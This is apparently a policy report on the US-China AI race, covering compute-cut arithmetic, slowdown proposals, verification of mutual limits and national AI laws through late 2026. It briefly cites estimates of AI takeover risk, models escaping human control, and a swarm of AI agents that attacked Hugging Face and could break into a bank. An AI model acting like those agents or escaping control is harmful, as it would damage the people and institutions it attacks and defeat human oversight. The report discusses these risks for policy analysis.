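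3. Allow only older models in AI research, for example those that finished training at least nine months earlier.
4. Set a maximum level of risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, and have outside assessors estimate it.

The AI Futures Project likes the risk limit best in principle, because it would slow companies down only when doing so made them safer. But it depends on assessors who can resist pressure from the companies, and nobody has yet shown that they can reliably quantify this kind of risk. The division of compute is easier to check.

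A release delay can hide the American lead without reducing it. If an American company finished a model in January but held it until a Chinese rival released an equally good one in October, the public would see no gap, even though the American company was nine months ahead. If the Chinese developer needed to learn from the American model, the delay would also push the Chinese release past October.

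Delaying a model's release does more to protect the lead than to improve safety. A company can still use its unreleased model to build the next one, so ChinaTalk doesn't count release delays as pacing. The rule about older models is weaker at protecting the lead. An American company could sell a new model at once but would have to wait nine months before using it in its own research, while a Chinese company that got access could use it immediately. Adding a release delay to the rule would fix this, but the American company would lose some sales. ChinaTalk expects American companies to lose money by slowing down, but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese companies.

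### How much lead a compute cut would cost

The Institute for Progress estimates that a 16-to-1 compute advantage over China gives a 13-month lead, or 3.25 months for each doubling of the advantage, before Chinese laboratories recover 6.5 months through distillation. The table below is a calculation from these figures, not a forecast, and assumes that Chinese compute stays the same.

| American compute | Ratio to China | Lead from compute alone | Lead if followers recover 6.5 months | Lead if followers recover half |
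|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 16 to 1 | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Cut by a quarter | 12 to 1 | 11.7 months | 5.2 months | 5.8 months |
| Halved | 8 to 1 | 9.75 months | 3.25 months | 4.9 months |
| Quartered | 4 to 1 | 6.5 months | 0 | 3.25 months |

Under the simplest assumption, American companies would keep half their lead if they gave up half their compute, and none of it if they gave up three-quarters. That assumption understates the lead in the last row, because a Chinese company that has caught up can't still be gaining 6.5 months by learning from the leader. The last column assumes instead that followers always recover half of the lead that compute would give. The true figure is probably between the two.

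Some evidence suggests that each doubling of training compute adds about the same amount of capability. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compares models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. In both, the length of task a model could complete grew steadily as its training compute multiplied.

The lead gained from each doubling of compute is less certain. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years, which works out to 3.6 to 7.2 months per doubling. At the upper end, halving American compute could erase the entire present lead.

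Ordinary safety rules would shrink the lead far less than this. Astral Codex Ten puts the burden of proposed rules at about 1% to 2%. If the whole burden came out of compute, the lead would shrink by one to three days with a doubling time of 3.25 months, and by less than a week with one of 7.2 months. Even a company that spent a fifth of its compute on monitoring its models would lose only about a month. People who oppose a testing requirement because of China therefore need to show that it would cause long delays, since it would take very little compute.

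The strictest proposals could erase the lead. If a company now spends half its compute on research, the AI Futures Project's proposed division of compute would cut that share to 5%. The Project assumes that published safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5%, so the effective cut is from 50% to 10%, or fivefold. By the same arithmetic, this would set the United States back 7.5 months, which is more than its whole lead if followers kept recovering 6.5 months. If they recovered half, the United States would still be almost three months ahead.

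These losses would also take time. If Chinese developers keep working at their present speed, the American lead can't shrink by more than one month per month, even if American companies stop completely. The AI Futures Project estimates that the lead is now four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up after a complete American halt, because Chinese companies would run out of American advances to copy.

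Slower growth in compute would shrink a country's lead gradually. If Chinese compute tripled every year, as the world's stock of AI chips roughly did in 2025, and American compute doubled half as often as Chinese compute, the United States would lose about 2.6 months of its lead each year. A lead of 6.5 months would then last about two and a half years.

The 16-to-1 ratio already includes the chips that Chinese laboratories rent abroad. If the November export rule cut those laboratories' compute in half, American companies could halve their own without changing the ratio.

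### Whether followers slow down with the leader

Recent delays at Chinese developers suggest that they depend on American models and chips. Zhipu planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. One person familiar with the matter blamed part of the delay on better safeguards against distillation and said the new chip rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, and its next flagship could slip to mid-2027.

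These reports rely on unnamed sources, and large models are often late for ordinary reasons. Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's performance. Still, the delays are consistent with how developers build models. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that measures against distillation mostly slow post-training, and therefore the updates between flagship models. He says limits on rented chips slow the large pre-training runs.

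An American slowdown would have a somewhat different effect, because Chinese companies would keep their rented chips and their access to every American model already on sale. They could go on learning from those models for some months. This help would fade gradually, so the gap could narrow before Chinese progress slowed.

Chinese developers also differ in how much they rely on American chips. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely most on Nvidia chips overseas, while others train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese hardware. Zhipu and DeepSeek are working with Huawei on systems that could replace American chips. Triolo calls 2027 a critical year for finding out whether those systems can sustain long training runs. If they can, China will depend less on the United States, which will then lose more of its lead by slowing down.

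### If AI speeds up its own development

These calculations assume that progress continues much as it has. But Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at CAISI who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, predicts much faster gains within a year or two as AI automates AI research (Christiano 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

A small lead could become a large one if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose the leader is six months ahead when its models become good enough to triple the speed of research. By the time the follower reaches the same point, the leader has made 18 months' worth of progress at the old speed. If the leader had slowed down enough for the follower to get there first, the follower would have had that advantage instead.

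This is the best argument against slowing down alone, and it is strongest just when the AI Futures Project most wants companies to slow down. The Project is confident that companies should slow down sharply once AI can replace all their software engineers, because the danger is greatest then too. Its members expect AI to reach that point between 2027 and 2030. In an example with invented but plausible numbers, going at full speed carries a 75% chance of AI taking over, and the United States could reduce this to about 40% without losing its lead. The Project would much rather have an agreement with China, because a 40% chance of losing control is still appalling.

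Christiano argues for slowing down now, until companies and governments have the security and risk management they would need to slow down later. A slowdown before research accelerates should reduce a side's lead by roughly as much as the ordinary arithmetic predicts. The time gained would also be less useful, because the models available for safety research are weaker. Members of the AI Futures Project disagree about whether a sharp slowdown today would be clearly good or roughly neutral.

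The Project tells anyone worried about losing that the United States could speed up again if China was about to overtake it. That seems realistic if the slowdown came from a rule on how companies divide their compute, because they would still have the chips and could quickly return them to research. Speeding up would be much harder after a halt to data-centre construction. American officials would also need to know how good China's unreleased models were, which they couldn't learn from public test scores.

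### Would China slow down too?

If the United States slowed down, China would partly slow down too, whether it wanted to or not, as long as its developers depend on American advances. It is much more doubtful that China would slow down deliberately. When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called for the two countries to coordinate on AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). This invitation to cooperate is not an offer to limit Chinese models.

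According to Astral Codex Ten, Beijing accepts that its models will trail for about ten years while it builds a chip industry, and hopes to win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons sooner. A government with that plan might welcome a cap on the most advanced models because it would give its chipmakers time to catch up, though that is also a reason for Washington to hesitate.

The case against a joint US-Chinese slowdown is that neither government has shown much interest in one. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reported before the two leaders' September summit that experts expected no such deal. *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems*, an opinion piece in the Indian Express, argues that both governments probably want AI that can find weaknesses in an enemy's software. It argues that they are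 more likely to agree to warn each other about accidents and to use common testing methods. So far they have agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

China is currently more likely to match new American restrictions than to match American restraint. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* expect Beijing to respond to any further chip controls with restrictions of its own. Nobody knows how it would respond to restraint, because the United States hasn't tried it. Trump rejects international rules on AI, so Washington is at least as large an obstacle to a joint limit as Beijing.

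The AI Futures Project suggests a way to find out without taking a big risk. The United States could start with a limit it can keep even if China doesn't adopt one, then tighten it if China adopts something similar and relax it if China speeds up. In the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe, this approach gives each side a reason to hold back. It works only if each side can see what the other is doing.

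### Checking a mutual limit

The Project estimates that slowing down alone can gain about a year, while an international agreement could gain years and perhaps decades. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the Project's full proposal, which centers on a joint regulatory regime with China. Inspectors would have to check three things, and the tools for checking them are at very different stages of development.

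| Check | What exists in late 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Count the chips | Customs records, company accounts and outside estimates | A reliable count of smuggled chips |
| Monitor large data centres | Satellite images of buildings and cooling equipment | A way to see what the chips inside are doing |
| Inspect training runs | METR's employee-level access at Anthropic | Access for foreign inspectors, and hardware that both governments trust |

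Chips are a good place to start because so few companies can make them. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* points out that this narrow supply chain gives governments a lot of leverage. 80,000 Hours expects about two-thirds of China's AI compute to come from American chips by the end of 2027, so American records should cover much of it, though they won't reliably cover smuggled chips.

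A limit on electricity would be the easiest to check. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China cap the gigawatts of new data centres they build. Satellites can already detect such large sites. But China's less efficient chips need roughly twice as much power for the same computing, so an equal cap would favour the United States. A cap also wouldn't stop algorithms from improving. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates that better algorithms make compute about 3.5 times as productive every year, which would let models keep improving in existing data centres.

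Limits on training are more precise but harder to enforce, because the same chips can train a model or serve customers. Reinforcement learning makes the two uses harder to tell apart, since the model spends much of its training producing answers, as it does for users. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban companies from training on customers' data or buying AI-generated data, and would place auditors inside them. Between rival countries, it also wants hardware controls, such as network taps that monitor a data centre's traffic or alterations that let a site run models but not train them. Engineers still have to develop much of this hardware. The Project thinks that without it, both countries might have to switch off most of their AI chips for a time.

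A limit on capability would also need an agreed way to measure it. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has suggested using perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing among when it predicts the next piece of text. A lower number means a better model. Perplexity would be a useful measure of pre-training, but it would miss most of what post-training adds, and inspectors would need access to the model to confirm the figure.

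In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that the American government speed up work on verification between countries that don't trust each other. They aren't sure that slowing down would do more good than harm, but they think it will stop being an option if nobody prepares for it. This seems right, and the preparation costs little. Governments can fund network taps and rehearse inspections long before they agree on a limit.

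### A hidden or stolen programme

The most serious objection to a mutual limit is that China could sign it and carry on in secret. It may already have enough chips to do so, since Epoch AI's estimate of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is about as large as xAI's total supply. A secret programme of that size could make a lot of progress while everyone else kept to the limit. If China also stole the weights of the best American model, the programme would start at the frontier.

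The main protection against a secret programme is the size of the data centre it would need. At the efficiency of recent American and Chinese data centres, 100,000 H100-equivalents need between 110 and 210 megawatts, and a site that large is hard to hide from satellites. Smuggled chips are presumably spread among many owners, so a government would have to gather them or link distant sites, and either would involve many people who might talk. A cluster like the one that trained DeepSeek's V3 needs only two to four megawatts and could pass for an ordinary data centre, but V3 is now far behind the frontier. Inspectors could miss some chips as long as they found any large programme before it overtook the others, and a longer American lead would give them more time.

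The risk of theft is also an argument against racing. The AI Futures Project points out that American companies are still far from able to keep out a determined government, so if a company rushes to build a much more powerful model, China may steal it. If American companies slowed down and spent the time on security, their lead could be larger when they built such models. This is a strong reply, provided they improve their security during the slowdown.

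The Chinese government has its own reason to fear cheating. American companies have far more chips and often keep their best models private for months, so a secret American programme could be much bigger than a Chinese one. Chinese officials would surely demand inspections inside American companies, and those companies would worry about losing trade secrets.

The AI Futures Project warns that if both sides agreed to a long pause and the agreement then collapsed, huge numbers of chips could be free for a sudden burst of development. It proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" to remove the temptation to start one.

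An AI programme would become easier to hide over time. If algorithms kept becoming 3.5 times more efficient each year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 29,000 after one year and 8,000 after two. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) proposes an agreement that restricts research as well as chips. This could slow the improvement, but research is much harder to monitor than a data centre. Satellites and chip counts might therefore be enough to police a pause of a year or two, but a decade-long pause would need inspections far more intrusive than either government has so far accepted.

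## What the rivalry has done to laws and agreements

Neither the United States nor China limits how capable a frontier model may become, and they have no agreement that does. American leaders often cite competition with China as the reason. This argument has helped keep binding safety rules out of federal law, though it has been less effective at keeping them out of state law. Europe has delayed some of its AI rules, but not those for the most capable models. China regulates chatbots quite strictly.

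### Washington against the states

In 2023 President Biden ordered the developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and didn't issue a detailed one of his own until June 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Only control AI needs is high IQ President’*. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, and much of the argument since then has been about whether the states may pass their own.

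The ten-year ban on state AI laws, which its supporters had promoted as a way to stay ahead of China, failed badly. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill on 1 July 2025, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. The administration then tried other ways to override the states:

- In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money.
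- In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict.

The executive order says the United States is in a race with adversaries and that American companies must be free of cumbersome regulation to win. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He is right that an executive order can't repeal a state law, but the government can still sue the states and withhold some grants.

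Such pressure may have helped weaken Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which would have made companies guard against discrimination when they used AI for decisions such as hiring. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker law based mainly on giving people notice. But Polis had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it, so the lawsuits probably weren't the only reason.

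### Laws the states passed anyway

A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down, and would have let the state sue over catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed it, partly because it thought federal rules would better serve American competitiveness and national security. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his main stated objection was that it regulated models by their size rather than by how people used them.

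A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires much less. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. The state can fine them up to $1 million for a violation, but it can't block a release. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in most cases in California.

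Connecticut also passed a broad AI law in 2026 after the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, asked the governor to veto it. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief executive, Matt Schruers, complains that states define AI products differently and sometimes make conflicting demands, and that this is hardest on small companies. This is a reasonable argument for one national law, but it doesn't depend on competition with China. CCIA also estimates, based on its own assumptions, that overriding state laws would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption.

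The state laws on frontier models are unlikely to reduce the United States' lead by much, since neither California nor New York requires months of testing before a release.

Opposition to federal control crosses party lines. The National Governors Association, which represents governors of both parties, wants the federal government to handle national and international risks while states continue to control how people use AI in areas the states already oversee, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, takes much the same position in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). He plans to reintroduce a bill that would make AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents.

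### The bill in Congress

The leading federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to pre-train, by the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, so the threshold is roughly thirty times higher. The bill would therefore leave out most of the companies that Schruers worries about.

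Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes an earlier draft that would have overridden state laws for three years. The July version would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk disclosure, independent audits and incident reporting. Fiefia objects that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

In November Trahan proposed instead that federal law set a minimum and leave stricter state laws in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her new version would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to help build new models with little human involvement. That requirement is much closer to what worries Amodei and the employees who signed the July letter. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes.

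Trahan's bill became more likely to pass after the November elections, in which Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. But if Trump vetoed it, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, including about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

Trump might well veto it. In September he said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that only China was happy about the "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centres. Vice President JD Vance objected more carefully. Yeni Şafak's *Trump warns AI critics serve China, claims US regulatory power* quotes him as saying that so many AI companies begging for regulation feels like "a bit of a Trojan horse". Large companies can benefit from rules that their smaller rivals can't afford to follow, though a high compute threshold makes this less likely.

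The rivalry has made Congress much readier to pass laws that slow Chinese AI developers than laws that might slow American ones, but it hasn't turned American politicians against regulation in general. The Republican Speaker of the House and the Democratic leader both support adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. The proposal gained support in November, when Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive 11 days after he resigned over a spying scandal.

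### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, three days after Trump promised not to put "brakes" on AI, he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on what he calls superintelligence. Silva (2026), in *Superintelligence Accord*, describes it as a one-page voluntary pledge. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

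The accord covers all of the leading American developers, which makes it better than a promise from Anthropic alone if they mainly hurry because of one another. It includes Meta and xAI, which had much worse safety grades than Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. But the accord gives companies a lot of freedom to choose the standards they are audited against, and it doesn't require anyone to delay a model. California's law is also modest, but a company that breaks it can be fined.

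### Europe's delays

European governments were already worried about foreign competition while they negotiated the EU's AI Act. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued that developers of general-purpose models should regulate themselves, partly to protect young European companies such as Mistral. The final law instead includes binding duties for these models.

The strictest duties apply to models that may pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The developer must test the model for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide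 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market.

European lawmakers have delayed a different part of the Act, its "high-risk" rules, which cover AI in areas such as hiring, credit, policing and medical devices.

| High-risk rules | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI used in sensitive decisions, such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 | 16 months |
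| AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 | 12 months |

The Commission's reasons for the delay were competitiveness and the fact that the technical standards companies need in order to comply weren't ready. The delay would probably have been shorter without the pressure to compete, but some delay was likely anyway.

Europe relaxed its rules for ordinary businesses that use AI but kept its rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. This is a fairly sensible way to limit catastrophic risk, and it does little to hold Europe back in the race because most of the companies affected are American. Enforcing the rules will be harder if the Commission wants to withdraw a leading American model from the European market. Trump has threatened tariffs over European technology rules before, and European businesses would also lose access to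 the model.

### Japan's law without fines

Japan considered a stricter law before it chose cooperation. In February 2024, legislators from the governing Liberal Democratic Party proposed a law that would have required developers of powerful models to report to the government, with penalties for noncompliance. The AI Promotion Act of 2025 dropped the penalties. It directs businesses to cooperate with government policy and sets up a national AI headquarters under the prime minister.

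Japan's AI Act names international competitiveness among its basic principles, so its connection with foreign competition is explicit. But legislators were more concerned about Japan's low use of AI and weak domestic industry than about beating China. Officials would need another law to punish a developer that ignored their advice, so the Act's main weakness is that it depends on companies caring about their reputation in Japan.

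### Does China leave AI alone?

On 24 September 2026, before his Washington summit with Xi, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also," according to The Standard's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails*. China does have comparable restrictions on AI, so he was wrong if he meant that it has none.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require more than lawful training data. A company that wants to offer the public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion must first pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. A 2024 technical standard describes how to test the model:

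1. The company prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering the risks in the standard, such as political content and discrimination. When it draws a sample of them, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
2. It prepares at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample.
3. It prepares another 500 that the model should answer. The model may refuse no more than 5% of a sample, so a company can't pass by making a chatbot that refuses everything.

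By March 2025, 346 services had registered in China. Since September 2025, China has also required AI-generated text, images, audio and video to carry a visible label and another in the file's metadata. Rules for human-like services, such as AI companions, followed in July 2026. The published draft would have required companies to watch for emotional dependence and remind users to take a break after two hours.

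China's approval process is closer to Sacks's "FDA for AI" than anything in American law is, yet Chinese companies still release models quickly. This weakens the claim that any check before release would be disastrous in a race. The comparison is only partial, because the Chinese tests mostly cover what a chatbot says. A test for whether a model can help design a biological weapon could take much longer.

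Trump's remark is closer to the truth about frontier development. China doesn't cap training compute or require proof that a model can't escape human control. Competition may also have softened its 2023 rules. The first draft, published five months after ChatGPT appeared, would have required AI-generated content to be true and accurate. The final version required only effective measures to improve accuracy, and it exempted companies' internal research.

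| Place | Main duties on model developers | Possible penalty | Change that competition probably encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | No comprehensive law | None | End of Biden's reporting rules |
| California | Publish a framework, report serious incidents | $1 million per violation | Weaker law than the 2024 bill |
| European Union | Test for and reduce systemic risks | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Delay to high-risk rules |
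| Japan | Cooperate with the government | None | No penalties, unlike the 2024 proposal |
| China | Pass an assessment, control content, label it | Fines under other laws, suspension of service | Softer 2023 rules and a research exemption |

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

In November 2023, Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The two main rivals thereby agreed on a description of the danger, though the declaration didn't commit any signatory to limits.

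By the Paris summit in February 2025, the emphasis had moved to investment and growth. Vance said there that hand-wringing about safety wouldn't win the AI future. China signed the final statement along with about 60 other countries, but the United States and Britain refused. Both the United States and China supported the declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026, along with more than 80 other countries. That declaration was voluntary and mostly about spreading the benefits of AI.

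The summits gained signatories as their commitments became weaker. American policy only partly explains this. France and India both wanted to attract AI companies, and neither would have gained much from a summit about slowing those companies down.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The clearest agreement so far is about nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use them, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The commitment was fairly easy to make, since neither country is known to have wanted AI to make that decision, but it gave later talks something to build on.

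Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to improve communication about AI risks. Fudan University saw the meeting as bringing AI into a more practical dialogue between the two countries. In July, Reuters reported plans for official talks on AI. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators took this as a sign that Washington was afraid of falling behind. Trump's own view was nearly the opposite. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said just after the September summit, as quoted in *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

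The September summit still produced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for the two governments to tell each other about AI incidents. Both governments announced the channel and promised faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

A channel like this could be useful. Suppose a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese bank. Chinese officials might think the American government had ordered the attack and respond in kind. A quick message that a company had lost control of its agents, with supporting technical details, could prevent that retaliation.

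The two governments haven't settled how the incident channel would work. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the White House didn't define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that nobody knows what each side would have to tell the other. Companies may also try to hide an accident, which could leave their government with nothing to report. The White House seemed to announce a working channel, but by the Shenzhen summit the two sides had agreed only "in principle to explore" such a mechanism, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

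The American government has also set a limit on the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". This rules out a new international regulator, but not necessarily an agreement between two countries.

### The Shenzhen understanding

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests would also be useful for any later limit on capability.

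Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. But no written statement after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Beijing's account was more general.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
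| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Military decisions | Humans always involved, according to Bessent | Not in the written account |
| Safety | "Joint guardrails", according to Trump | More coordination, technology under human control |
| Competition | "We must stay ahead", according to Bessent | Not in the written account |
| Limit on development | None | None |

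Bessent's statements leave it unclear how much control humans would have. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, but also that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A drone that chooses its own target would break the first rule but might be allowed under the second. "Involved" is also vague, since an officer who has ten seconds to approve a computer's recommendation is involved but may not really be deciding anything.

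Bessent also told CNBC that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", which is hard to believe. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI so that it can decide faster than its opponents. Each side therefore has a reason to remove humans from decisions if it suspects that the other has done so, and outsiders can't easily check whether either has. On 30 September the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, also announced an Autonomous Warfare Command for AI and drones (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*).

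Trump's tone changed a little in Shenzhen. Two months earlier he had said that he and Xi both wanted to leave AI alone. After Shenzhen he told Fox News that they "both want regulations, moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as the regulations didn't destroy trillions of dollars of value. This is the nearest he has come to accepting a joint rule, but he didn't say what the regulations would be, and Beijing hasn't published anything that confirms either account in those terms.

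None of these arrangements limits the compute, training or release of a model, or lets either country inspect the other. They could still lead to something stronger. Some people have compared the incident channel to the "red telephone", the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, nine years before they signed their first agreement limiting long-range missiles. Nine years would be far too slow if Amodei is even roughly right about AI, but the hotline was worth having in the meantime.

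### Pax Silica and the G20

The United States has made more progress with friendly countries than with China. Pax Silica, an American-led group formed in December 2025, aims to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals to chips. On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed the group's San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, according to Asianet Newsable. The partners are Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

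Japan and South Korea, which supply chipmaking equipment and memory, are the most important partners for chips. No member of the European Union signed, including the Netherlands, where ASML is based. Japan gains some protection against shortages, and perhaps more influence in Washington, but it also ties itself more closely to the American side.

The members of Pax Silica are cooperating to win the race. Their declaration covers supply chains and security, but not how carefully members develop AI. The group might still help safety indirectly, since the governments that control the supply of chips could one day help enforce a limit on them. But Chinese officials are likely to see it as another attempt to contain China, which has its own group, WAICO. Countries outside both groups may feel pressure to choose between American chips and Chinese models.

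The G20, which includes the United States, China, Japan and the European Union, could in theory bring the rivals together. *G20 ministers agree on six-part framework for emerging technology* (2026) reports that the group's technology ministers adopted a statement in September covering AI, research, intellectual property, workers and supply chains. But the United States holds the presidency this year and planned to press the other members not to create new bodies to oversee AI, according to Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (2026).

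The G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December 2026, and Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of the year there. AsiaOne reports that the two governments still have to settle their planned tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027. Those subjects will probably take up more of the meeting than AI.
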